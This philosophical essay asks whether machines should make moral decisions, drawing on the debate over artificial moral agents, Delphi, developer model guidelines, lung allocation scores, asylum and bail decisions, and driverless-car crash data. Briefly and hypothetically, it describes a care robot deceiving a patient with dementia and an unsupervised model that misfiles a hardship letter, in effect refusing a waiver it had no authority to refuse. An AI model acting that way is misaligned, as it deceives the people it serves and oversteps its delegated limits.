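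In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) speak of a "false inevitability". They point out that the existence of landmines doesn't oblige any government to lay them, and that there may be an ethical case for getting rid of the ones it has. People likewise decide whether to release driverless cars and autonomous weapons, and the law could require a person to stay involved in their decisions. Sison and Redín also thought that market pressure was easing, because Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in driverless cars. That now looks wrong, since driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. But their comparison with landmines doesn't depend on it. Many governments renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997, long after armies had started using them.

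Erica Neely, also writing in the joint reply, doubts that people will stop. She argues that machines lie on a spectrum from toasters to general artificial intelligence, that people have already started along it, and that it seems to be human nature to keep going. Her forecast is plausible, but it concerns all machines over several decades, and one agency can still have its officials decide waivers this year. If a program refused the family a waiver, the agency couldn't justify the refusal by telling them that someone was bound to build the program.

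### Where safety runs out

One argument for moral machines is that if machines are going to be near people anyway, moral reasoning might make them less dangerous. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers already know how to prevent harm. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that machine ethicists who only want safe machines should call them safe, because calling them moral encourages people to believe that the machines care about them.

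Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not always enough, and describe three kinds of case. A robot that only avoids causing harm won't pull a drowning person out of a river. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to put some patients before others, whatever its safety features. A robot that pursued only safety would try to make a patient take every pill, even if the patient had decided to refuse. They think the machine needs moral reasoning in such cases, provided that passing the decision to a person is "impossible, too inefficient, too slow" or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

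Sison and Redín reply that safety rules, such as one against standing between the robot and the water, could deal with the river case, and that someone could build a separate rescue robot. A machine would face the other two conflicts only if people put it in that position, and a law can prohibit that, much as laws stop minors from buying guns. They also ask what anyone gains by giving a decision to a fast machine that can't take responsibility for it.

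A lot depends on the proviso about passing the decision to a person. Formosa and Ryan's argument is strongest when a driverless car has to brake in an emergency, because there is no time to ask anyone. The official can take a week over the family's file, so "too slow" hardly applies to her. "Too inefficient" might, but it is a far looser condition. Asking a person nearly always costs more than running a program, so if cost alone were enough, the proviso would cover most decisions in public administration. Formosa and Ryan don't say how much inefficiency is too much, and they regard a systematic account of when to leave people out of the loop as future work.

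Allen and his colleagues argued that "ethical subroutines" will matter more as systems become more sophisticated and work in more settings, because engineers can't foresee every situation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the setting instead. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this harms nobody because all it can do is play Go. Robbins later called this approach envelopment. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone with a plate.

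Formosa and Ryan object that a box for driverless cars would have to be a special zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Outside the zone, people would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and even inside it a car could break down in front of another. This is a serious objection for roads, but a benefits agency can build a box much more easily, by letting a program write off debts under 50 euros and sending every larger debt to an official. The box works because it keeps out the cases that need judgement, so it gives the agency no reason to automate those cases too.

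### Trust, misuse and better judgement

Machine ethicists also hope that people will trust a machine that has morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer, or the process that produced it. They also find it inconsistent for machine ethicists to say that robots need morals because nobody can predict what complex robots will do, and then to expect the public to trust these robots. Formosa and Ryan concede that trust doesn't count for or against machines with morals in general. A care robot with moral principles might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine, which would make it less trustworthy.

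A moral machine might refuse to help someone do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that it could tell when someone is doing wrong. They imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and is trying to escape a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. Formosa and Ryan use the same example to support moral machines, because the car is applying a fixed rule, and a machine that could consider her danger might let her go. They are right that the rigid rule is the problem here, but a button connecting her to a person who could release the lock would also work.

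The boldest claim is that machines would be better at morality than people. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few human beings live as moral saints, but a robot could. On this view, a robot would be impartial and never tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that consistency is a public good only if people know the moral truths in advance, and that emotions may be part of good moral judgement. They also worry about the loss of moral skill.

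Formosa and Ryan think they can defend the claim without any theory of moral truth. Suppose a driver has a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill the person in the car, and hitting a child. A human driver will act on instinct, whereas a car might have time to consider what is morally at stake, and it is better to do so than not. This shows at most that a machine can do better than a person who has no time to think. The official has time to think, so anyone who claims that the machine is better than she is needs evidence about the decisions each of them makes.

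The remaining reason to build moral machines is the hope of learning about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that programming ethical theories will help, because people don't reason by such theories. Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, a program by the Andersons that derived a principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements. The Andersons claim that nobody had stated it before. Winfield also regards moral machines as a way to test scientific ideas about moral behaviour, but is sceptical about using them in the real world. These views are consistent, because researchers can study how a machine weighs hardship in a laboratory without letting it decide whether anyone pays.

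### The moratorium and the burden of proof

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that machine ethicists must now give better reasons. In the meantime, they want a moratorium on commercialising robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the issues.

Winfield, in Poulsen and colleagues, calls this plea premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. If they ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first and then stricter oversight than for ordinary robots. He therefore disagrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins more about timing than about the need for caution.

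Other critics deny that a lack of good reasons can justify a ban. Companies sell many things that nobody has shown a need for. A ban would restrict buyers who know what they are getting and stop engineers from doing work they have chosen, so whoever proposes it has to show that the product does harm. If the harm is that the word "moral" misleads people, there are milder remedies, such as rules on advertising.

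These are good objections when someone buys a care robot for himself. They are much weaker in the debt office, where the agency buys the machine and the family has to live with the decisions because it can't take its debt to another agency. The burden of proof should therefore fall on anyone who wants to forbid a private purchase, and on any public body that wants a machine to settle people's cases.

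Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, also accepts research but opposes early practical and commercial use. He imagines a chief executive who buys a "moral replica", a program that decides as she would, and has it manage whole branches of her company. She can settle many more cases in the same time, but she has replaced the managers who might have corrected her. Herzog expects the market to reward this kind of efficiency more than better moral thinking. He admits such risks are speculative, but his example is useful because the replica makes no mistakes by its owner's standards, and the harm comes from how much power it gives her.

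### Whether a machine can act at all

Sison and Redín think both sides have argued about practical benefits without first saying what a moral agent is. They take their own account from Aristotle. A voluntary act begins in the agent, who wants something and knows what she is doing. To judge the act, one has to consider what she did, why, and in what circumstances. Giving money to help the poor is morally different from giving the same sum for publicity.

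On this account a machine can't act voluntarily, because it has no desires and its goals come from people. Sison and Redín therefore count it as an instrument of production (*poiesis*), which people judge by how well it serves its purpose. Action (*praxis*) also reflects on the character of whoever performs it, and they hold that only humans are capable of it.

If Sison and Redín are right, the waiver program is not a moral agent, but that alone doesn't forbid the agency to use it. The program would still settle debts, and the agency would be responsible for the results. Sison and Redín similarly hold a passenger responsible for a crash after the passenger ignores a driverless car's instructions and climbs into the back seat on a busy highway. Their argument therefore supports not blaming machines more clearly than it supports not delegating decisions to them. It also relies on the claim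 that a machine only follows instructions from outside. That claim needs more defence for programs that learn from examples, because they may weigh things in ways that nobody wrote down.

### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle gave this debate a concrete case in October 2021, when they put a language model called Delphi online. They had trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Anyone could type in an act and receive a short moral verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. Its verdicts evidently took the purpose of an act into account. But visitors soon found that they could get approving verdicts on terrible acts, sometimes just by adding that the act would make everyone happy.

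Better training could reduce such errors, but it would not remove the objection that Talat and colleagues raised in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argued that people work out what is right by debating it, and that those who pass judgement can be challenged and have to answer for what they say. Delphi was not accountable to anyone, so in their view its verdicts closed off a debate that ought to stay open.

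Delphi's makers had warned that it was a research prototype and not a source of advice. In a 2025 account, they presented it as an experiment in whether a machine can learn people's moral judgements. They acknowledged that it had picked up people's biases, and suggested combining what a model learns from examples with principles that people state explicitly. Predicting what people would say is different from telling them what to do, but the difference was hard to see on the website because an answer such as "it's wrong" could be read as either.

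Delphi's verdicts were not binding, and a visitor who disliked one could close the page. The objection by Talat and colleagues is therefore more serious when a program writes a refusal letter for the debt office. If no official can explain or change the decision, the family loses the chance to argue its case as well as the money.

### General-purpose models in 2026

The moratorium wouldn't have covered Delphi, because it was free, and it would hardly cover the systems that matter most now. Companies sell general-purpose language models as assistants for all kinds of work, and moral advice is only one of their uses. Herzog saw early that people might act on what such models write, and suggested that the output of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could pass for management directives. As of 2026, people ask such models whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a care home, and businesses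 let them work for hours without a person approving each step.

Developers have responded by publishing documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, includes rules on whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. The company says there that it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to setting strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. For now, it also wants the models to put not undermining human oversight ahead of their broader ethical judgement.

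Most of this guidance concerns how a model should handle moral questions. But by prioritizing oversight, Anthropic also partly answers whether the model should settle them. The company wants people to be able to correct the model even when the model judges that they are wrong.

For a company that sells a general-purpose model, one version of the question is now moot. Someone will ask the model about a dilemma, and it will have to give an opinion, list the considerations or decline to answer. Each of these is a way of handling a moral question, and the company has to choose among them. But asking a model for advice doesn't hand it the decision, so if the mother asks a chatbot whether to contest the debt, she can still do as she likes.

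Long unsupervised tasks are harder to classify. Suppose the agency has a model sort its backlog overnight and keeps every waiver decision for the official. The model still has to decide which files are complete and whether the mother's letter, in which she mentions the rent but never uses the word "hardship", counts as a request for a waiver. If it files the letter as general correspondence, the official never sees it, the agency starts deducting money, and the model has in effect refused a waiver, though nobody gave it the power to do so.

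General-purpose models have extended the question of whether machines should make moral decisions to many small decisions that agencies may not recognise as moral. An agency has to ask this question when it sets the model's permissions, for instance by requiring that any letter mentioning rent, illness or a lost job go to an official. The developer's published guidance can't replace this step, because the developer doesn't know which letters entitle the sender to a hearing under housing law.

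## What changes when a moral decision is fixed in advance

An agency that writes its waiver rules into a program, or tells a language model which letters to pass on, makes its choice before any family has written in. The official in the debt office decides about one family with its file in front of her, while the people who program the machine set a policy for everyone whose file will ever fit a certain description. The same moral standards may not apply to choosing a policy and performing a single act.

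Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that people may sometimes program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person to do. They reject the simplest view, which is that the same standards apply to programming a machine as to acting oneself. They call this view the Reduction to Acts Thesis. It holds that people may program a machine to do a certain kind of thing in a situation if and only if an impartial person would be allowed to do it in that situation. If the thesis were true, an agency would only have to work out what a fair official should do about each kind of family, and then program that.

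Francis and Karhu think that the ethics of programming is closer to the ethics of acquiring dispositions than to the ethics of acting. Someone who programs a car to brake hard for pedestrians has given the car a disposition but hasn't yet braked for anyone. The car may never have a pedestrian in its path, or it may have several.

A disposition can have effects even if it is never acted on. In one example, a police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that immediately kill everyone at the scene, including the hostages, and announces this publicly. If kidnappers believe the announcement, nobody takes hostages and nobody dies. Programming the robots this way might well be permissible, although it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping.

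This argument works only when people know the policy and can adjust to it. A harsh published rule might discourage families from hiding income, but it wouldn't prevent an honest mistake like that of the family in the debt office, who misread a confusing form.

### The medical robot

Francis and Karhu's second argument, which doesn't depend on deterrence, concerns three unconscious patients with the same rare disease. Ali, Bianca and Annabelle have blood types A, B and AB. The disease will soon progress to the same stage in all three patients, and that stage is equally likely to be A, B or AB. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A robot can give a drug to all three patients or to none. The drug kills the patient who would have lived without it and cures the other two.

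Suppose the disease has reached the A stage and a doctor knows it. If she gives the drug, she kills Ali, who would otherwise have been fine, to save Bianca and Annabelle. Most people think this is wrong, including many who would turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one.

Now suppose someone has to program the robot before the disease progresses, and nobody can change the program later. Each patient has a 2/3 chance of dying without the drug and a 1/3 chance with it. Programming the robot to give the drug is therefore in every patient's interest and seems permissible. But the robot will then do exactly what the doctor may not do. If both judgements are right, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

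The programmer knows that the drug will kill somebody but not whom, and it is fair to ask why not knowing the name should matter. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve put this objection as the Principle of Full Information, which says that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. By this principle, since the programmer knows that she ought to withhold the drug at any of the three stages, she ought to withhold it now.

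The first of Francis and Karhu's two replies is that the principle conflicts with other things most people believe. According to common sense, preventing one death takes priority over preventing any number of headaches. Yet the extra traffic from delivering millions of painkillers is bound to kill a few people. Someone with full information would know who would die and would stop the deliveries, so the principle implies that we should stop them now, which few people seriously believe.

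In their second reply, they split the drug into three, one for each patient. Ali's drug cuts his own risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. Giving it to him is like performing a dangerous operation on an unconscious cancer patient who would probably die without it, which is clearly permissible when the risks are this far apart. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's drugs. But giving all three drugs has the same result as giving the single drug to everyone. The principle doesn't rule out any one of these steps, because each drug might save or kill its patient.

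The second reply is better because the three-drug example gives a positive reason for treating the patients. The painkiller example shows only that the principle conflicts with ordinary practice, not which of the two we should give up. The conclusion still depends on the view that the doctor may not kill Ali. Utilitarians think the doctor may, so they see no difference between the doctor and the programmer and can keep the thesis.

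Francis and Karhu claim only that a policy gains *some* justification from being in everyone's interest beforehand. They discuss a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which an automatic process picks ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them, and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Frick thinks that starting the process is wrong, even though each child might do better with the lottery than without it. He argues that every stage of a procedure must be justifiable to each person at the time, even if a machine carries it out. Francis and Karhu reply that it seems just as wrong to press a button that kills ten random children at once so that doctors can study their bodies, although nobody ever sacrifices an identified child. They suspect that the wrong lies in killing children to use their bodies.

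The argument also relies on the patients having equal chances. If an agency automatically refuses incomplete files, a family that moves often or reads the language poorly can tell in advance that it is likely to be refused. The policy is not a fair gamble for that family, even if it speeds up every case and families do better on average. An agency that wants to use this argument would have to check how each recognisable group fares, not only the average over all families.

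### Rare cases at scale

Programmers might hope to ignore situations that hardly ever arise. Francis and Karhu discuss a suggestion by Talbot and colleagues that the moral constraint against harming someone may weaken faster than the probability of harm falls. If so, a programmer could give the constraint little weight in a type of collision that a car has only a 0.01% chance of ever having.

Francis and Karhu doubt that constraints work like this, and they point out that the suggestion fails anyway for a company that sells 100,000 cars. The chance that none of the cars has that type of collision is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%, and the company should expect about ten such collisions. Similarly, an official can reasonably wait to deal with a one-in-ten-thousand family until one turns up, but an agency that programs 100,000 decisions has in effect already decided the cases of about ten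 such families, whether or not anyone thought about them.

### Equity, and who may interfere

A much older worry about deciding in advance appears in book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle observes that laws are general, and that on some matters no general statement can be correct. Lawgivers therefore legislate for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. When it does, someone should correct it by deciding as the lawgiver would have if he had been present and known the facts. Aristotle calls this equity (*epieikeia*), and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. He thinks the fault lies in the variety of human affairs and not in the law or the lawgiver, so better drafting would reduce the need for equity without removing it.

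If Aristotle is right, whoever fixes a decision in advance should leave someone with discretion to depart from it. This conflicts with the argument from the medical robot. Suppose a nurse sees that the robot is about to give the drug and that Ali will die of it. If it would be wrong to kill Ali knowingly, it seems right for her to stop the robot, but then there was no point in programming it. Francis and Karhu call this the circumvention problem. One of their answers limits their claim to machines that nobody can stop. For an agency, this would mean the highest degree of delegation, where the machine's decision is final. Their other answer is that the nurse may be permitted to leave the robot alone, much as people should stand by the result of a fair lottery even if they would have divided things differently without one.

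The second answer can be reconciled with Aristotle, whose judge asks what the lawgiver would have said about the case at hand. The robot's programmer foresaw that one patient would die and accepted it for the sake of all three, so a nurse who stops the drug isn't correcting an oversight. If the disease instead reached a fourth stage that nobody had imagined, stopping the robot would be the kind of correction Aristotle had in mind. An official reviewing a refused waiver could use the same test, and reverse the refusal if the program missed a hardship that the law was meant to relieve. This is hard to do because agencies seldom write down which bad outcomes they foresaw and accepted. Without such a record, the official has to guess, and families lose some of the protection that rules give them against arbitrary officials.

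### A score for lungs

American hospitals have used a moral calculation of this kind since 9 March 2023. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the waiting patients by a composite allocation score, and hospitals receive offers in that order. Before then, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes national transplant policy, sorted patients into 36 classes. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that under that system, a far sicker patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of one 249 nautical miles away with the donor's exact blood type.

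The new score ran from 0 to 100, with these maximum points:

- 25 for urgency, based on how long the patient would probably live in the next year without a transplant
- 25 for expected survival in the five years after a transplant
- 15 for being hard to match, with 5 each for blood type, antibodies and height
- 20 for having joined the list before the age of 18
- 5 for having once donated an organ
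- 10 for being near the donor

The OPTN's lung committee chose these weights. It first had analysts work out how much weight the old system had implicitly given each factor, and they found that distance accounted for 81% of an adult's priority. It then invited professionals, patients and the public to compare the factors in pairs, and 196 people did. They wanted distance to count for about 10%, and the committee agreed. They also wanted to give former donors about 12%, but the committee settled on 5%, partly because former donors very rarely need lungs. Simulations suggested that weighting urgency and later survival equally would save the most lives.

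The committee also made moral choices when it shaped the curves that convert a patient's condition into points. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, because a day of life gained counts the same for everyone. Points for urgency rise more and more steeply as death approaches. The committee reasoned that someone with four days left loses a quarter of their remaining chances with each day, while someone with a hundred days loses only 1%.

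Two invented patients show how the ranking works. A donor with type O blood dies 30 nautical miles from Carla's hospital and 600 from David's. Carla has type A blood and is expected to live 300 days of the next year without a transplant, or 1,510 days of the five years after one. David has type O blood, and his figures are 200 days and 1,250. Both are adults, and nothing else that affects the ranking differs between them. A patient expected to live *d* days of the next year without a transplant gets 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24 urgency points, so Carla gets 0.8 and David 3.4. The table shows their scores under the original formula and after each of two later changes, calculated from the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

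| | Carla, March 2023 | David, March 2023 | Carla, Sept. 2023 | David, Sept. 2023 | Carla, May 2026 | David, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Survival after transplant | 20.7 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| Blood type | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Distance | 10.0 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 14.8 | 9.8 |
| **Total** | **31.5** | **29.1** | **31.8** | **33.6** | **35.4** | **33.9** |

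Carla comes first under the original score, David after the first change, and Carla again after the second. Nothing about either patient has changed.

### The blood-type error

The first change corrected a mistake. David can receive lungs only from type O donors, about half of the total, while Carla can use lungs from about 86% of donors. The committee wanted the score to make up for this, but it put blood type, antibodies and height on one steep curve, which gave most of the points to patients whom almost no donor would match. Miller and Alcorn wrote that the common curve turned an ethical discussion about these weights into one based on "objective and measurable medical criteria". But somebody had chosen that curve, and on it a patient who could not use half of all donors earned 0.455 points out of 5.

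The committee had decided against giving blood type more weight because its simulations predicted that type O patients would get more transplants anyway. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that their transplants instead fell from 308 in the three months before the new score to 276 in the three months after, while every other blood type gained. Their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they were still about half of the people waiting. Analysts looking for the reason found that the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the transplants it predicted were impossible.

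The committee kept the 5-point maximum and changed the curve. Type O patients now got all 5 points, type B patients 2.2382 and type A patients 0.3032. The committee rejected a straight line, which would also have given types A and B more points, because the estimated median distance between donor and hospital would have been 467 nautical miles instead of 409. The board approved the new points on 22 September (OPTN, 2023), and they took effect five days later. Over the next three months, transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6%, and deaths on the waiting list stayed level or fell for every blood type, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*.

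The episode shows how a mistake in a policy differs from a mistake by one doctor. A doctor who underestimates how hard it is to match type O patients harms her own patients, but her colleagues may not make the same error. The score put every type O patient in the country at a disadvantage from its first day. But because the error was uniform and the network was tracking the numbers, people found it within months. The same bias scattered across dozens of hospitals might have gone unnoticed for years.

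It also shows why Francis and Karhu's argument doesn't automatically cover a policy like this one. The patients in their example know their blood types but not which stage is coming, so each has the same chance. Here, type O patients could have known from the start that the score would disadvantage them.

The network had provided for equity in individual cases. A hospital that thinks a patient's score is too low can ask a review board for more points on anything except distance, and nine reviewers vote within five days. The committee relied on this process to cover a gap it had noticed in its rules. A patient who joins the list just before turning 18 gets 20 points and one who joins just after gets none, even if a doctor was late with the referral. The committee left such patients to apply for an exception rather than write another rule.

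But exceptions couldn't have fixed the blood-type error, which affected half the waiting list. By mid-August 2023 only 16 patients had won extra points for being hard to match. Fixing the error required changing the rule itself, and that change came too late for any type O patient who had died waiting over the summer. Because neither kind of correction can replace the other, a fixed policy needs someone who can correct single cases and someone who can correct the rule.

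### What people chose and what the machine worked out

The second change was a deliberate shift in priorities. Officials had noticed that organ agencies were increasingly offering lungs to patients out of order. In November 2025 the OPTN board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of distance from 10 to 15 points and reduce the other weights in proportion, hoping that simpler logistics would lead people to follow the ranking. The change took effect in May 2026 and lapses after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says that the lung committee unanimously opposed it, fearing that more of the sickest patients would die on the list. The computer applies whatever weights are chosen, and the board and the committee disagreed about how much a patient's urgency should count against the difficulty of flying lungs across the country.

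People made nearly all the moral choices in this calculation. They chose which facts count and which, like the number of a patient's children, don't. They also set the weights, the curves and the cut-off at 18, and decided who can grant exceptions. The machine did the arithmetic, which put Carla ahead of David. No person decided that order, since nobody on the committee had heard of either of them.

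Responsibility for the survival predictions is harder to assign. People chose the factors that go into them, such as age, diagnosis and how far a patient can walk in six minutes, but the weight of each factor came from a statistical model fitted to past patients. Adults get no points for being young, yet age affects both predictions. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the two directors of a transplant program in Florida complain that older patients often score lower as a result, even though a transplant would help them a good deal. The committee is responsible for this effect because it chose to reward long survival, but it didn't set the effect's size.

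The prediction of five-year survival is also weak. By the committee's own figures, it correctly identifies which of two patients will live longer in about 59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The committee accepted this because some 90% of patients survive the first year, so a one-year forecast would hardly distinguish between them. Carla's lead of 3.6 points on survival rests on the five-year forecast. The score as a whole may still be a large improvement. A study of 24,368 patients, summarised in the trade magazine OR Manager, found that a smaller share died or left the list under the score.

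It is harder to say who chose what if a hospital asks a language model instead. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models from 2024 and 2025 the same 14 choices 60 times. Each choice was between two kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People who had faced the same choices went against the majority of their group 17% of the time, while the models went against their own usual answer 0.2% to 6% of the time. The models also rarely chose a coin toss when offered one. When the patients differed only in number of dependants, one model favoured the patient with fewer, unlike most people.

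The dilemmas were simplified, and the researchers could bring the models closer to people's choices with a little extra training. But a model that answers so consistently is in effect applying a policy, even if the hospital believes it is deciding case by case. Nobody voted on how much a dependant should count, and patient groups have no published weight that they could ask the hospital to change.

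## The case for handing decisions over

A machine that repeats one mistake across a whole country is alarming, but the people it would replace make mistakes too. Suppose officials in the debt office wrongly refuse a waiver to thirty families in every thousand, and a program would wrongly refuse twenty. If the agency keeps the officials, ten more families in every thousand will have to repay money they should have kept, and some will fall behind on the rent. These families are worse off because the agency insisted on a human decision, even though nobody, including the families themselves, can tell which ones they are.

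The best argument for delegation is that a machine could wrong or injure fewer people than whoever would otherwise decide, even if it is neither wise nor conscious. Critics then have to compare the machine with the people who actually make these decisions. Weizenbaum would have objected even to a program that matched an excellent judge, but a real defendant gets whichever judge is available. The argument therefore depends on how often people get such decisions wrong and whether anyone can show that a machine does better.

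### Two judges in one courthouse

American immigration judges decide whether people who say they fled persecution may stay in the country. Administrators assign each court's cases to even out workloads, without regard to merit, so judges in the same court should see a roughly similar mix. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions that 225 judges made between January 2000 and August 2004. Of two judges in the same Miami court, one granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and the other to 88%. New York judges granted asylum in 52% of cases from countries that produce many successful claims, but individual judges' rates ranged from 6% to 91%.

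If those two Miami judges had decided the same 100 Colombian cases at their recorded grant rates, one would have granted 5 and the other 88, so they would have disagreed about at least 83. If every case has a right answer, one of them would have been wrong each time they disagreed, making their average error rate at least 41.5%. A typical judge probably does better, because these two were the extremes of a large court and the law may leave room for either answer in some cases. The calculation also doesn't show which judge was wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that the judge with the unusual record might be the one deciding fairly.

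Differences this large have persisted. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from TRAC, a nonprofit project that collects court data, shows that individual judges' grant rates over the six years to August 2025 ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. Part of the gap may come from differences in applicants' nationalities, or in how many had lawyers or were detained.

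A program that applied one standard to everyone would end this lottery, but judges can agree and still be wrong. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94.1% of asylum cases in June 2026. Two judges who each deny 94% of similar cases must agree on at least 88% of them, and they could be wrong in most of those cases. A program trained on a court's past decisions would give everyone roughly the court's average answer, and nobody has shown that the average is right.

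Uneven judges also offer some protection that a single program wouldn't. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* describes law professor Stephen Legomsky's reply to the asylum study. He warned against drastic remedies and thought people may have to live with some of the inconsistency. The rise in denials lends him some support. Denials rose while 279 judges, equal to about 38% of the earlier bench, lost or left their jobs over two fiscal years. With a program, a government could get the same result by changing one threshold. But the protection is limited, because three-quarters of the 130 judges who stayed throughout also denied a larger share of cases than in 2021.

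Asylum decisions involve moral judgement, since a judge has to decide how much danger justifies asylum and how much doubt to hold against a frightened witness. The evidence shows that people exercise this judgement very unevenly, but it includes no test of whether a machine would do better.

### Predicting who will come back to court

Bail decisions allow a more direct comparison. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or keep him in jail. The economist Mullainathan and a co-author complain that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

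He had earlier helped to test a program on this task. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested by the New York police between 2008 and 2013. They trained the program to predict who would miss a court date from facts such as age, charges and criminal record.

Comparing the program with judges is hard because nobody knows whether the people judges jailed would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round this by comparing lenient and strict judges who had similar cases. They started with the people lenient judges had released, because court records showed what those people did next. They had the program pick the riskiest of them to jail until the share in jail matched a strict judge's. Then they checked whether the people still free missed fewer court dates than those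 the strict judges had released.

In a citywide simulation, the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

These figures measure prediction, not moral judgement. The program ranked defendants by risk, but it couldn't determine how much risk justifies jailing someone no court has convicted. It also couldn't choose between fewer missed court dates and fewer people in jail, which may be the most important choice in the system. A judge who releases more people than a program recommends may predict just as well but value liberty more. To test whose predictions are better, researchers have to compare them at the same release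 rate.

Later criticism has concerned race and the tools courts use. A program can be more accurate than judges overall and still recommend release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who pose the same risk. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that their program could improve on the judges while reducing racial disparities, but this is hard to confirm in a working court, because misconduct before trial can be observed only among people whom judges release. Their program was also experimental, while COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American judges have consulted for years, predicts correctly in only slightly more than 65% of cases.

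The comparison also omits a cheaper remedy. Some people miss court because they forget the date or can't get there, and a text message or a bus ticket might solve that. If so, the court is partly responsible for both the judge's errors and the program's, and it could reduce those errors by helping defendants appear as well as by ranking them better.

### Driverless cars

The evidence about driving is better, because crashes are easier to count than unjust decisions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and other researchers at Waymo, a driverless taxi company. It compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles with police records of crashes by human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and none of the eleven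 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. Waymo put the reduction for all injury crashes at 79% in its comment in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Robotaxis work late at night and in crowded districts, when and where people crash more often, so comparing them with the average human crash rate could make them look worse than they are. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) adjusted for this over 127 million miles. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 90% fewer with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had at the same times and places. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reprints a company post in which Waymo says the study is one of two that have passed peer review.

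All these researchers work for the company whose cars they assessed, which makes an independent check valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. During the study period, 2021 to 2024, companies had to report even trivial bumps by driverless cars, while human drivers often didn't report theirs. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

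The benefit varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure comes from just two crashes. No one died, but at the human rate one would expect only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several companies, compared how often serious crashes of driverless and human-driven cars injured someone, and attributed about 42% of the difference to empty vehicles. Some of this is a real benefit, since nobody was hurt, but empty cars also add traffic.

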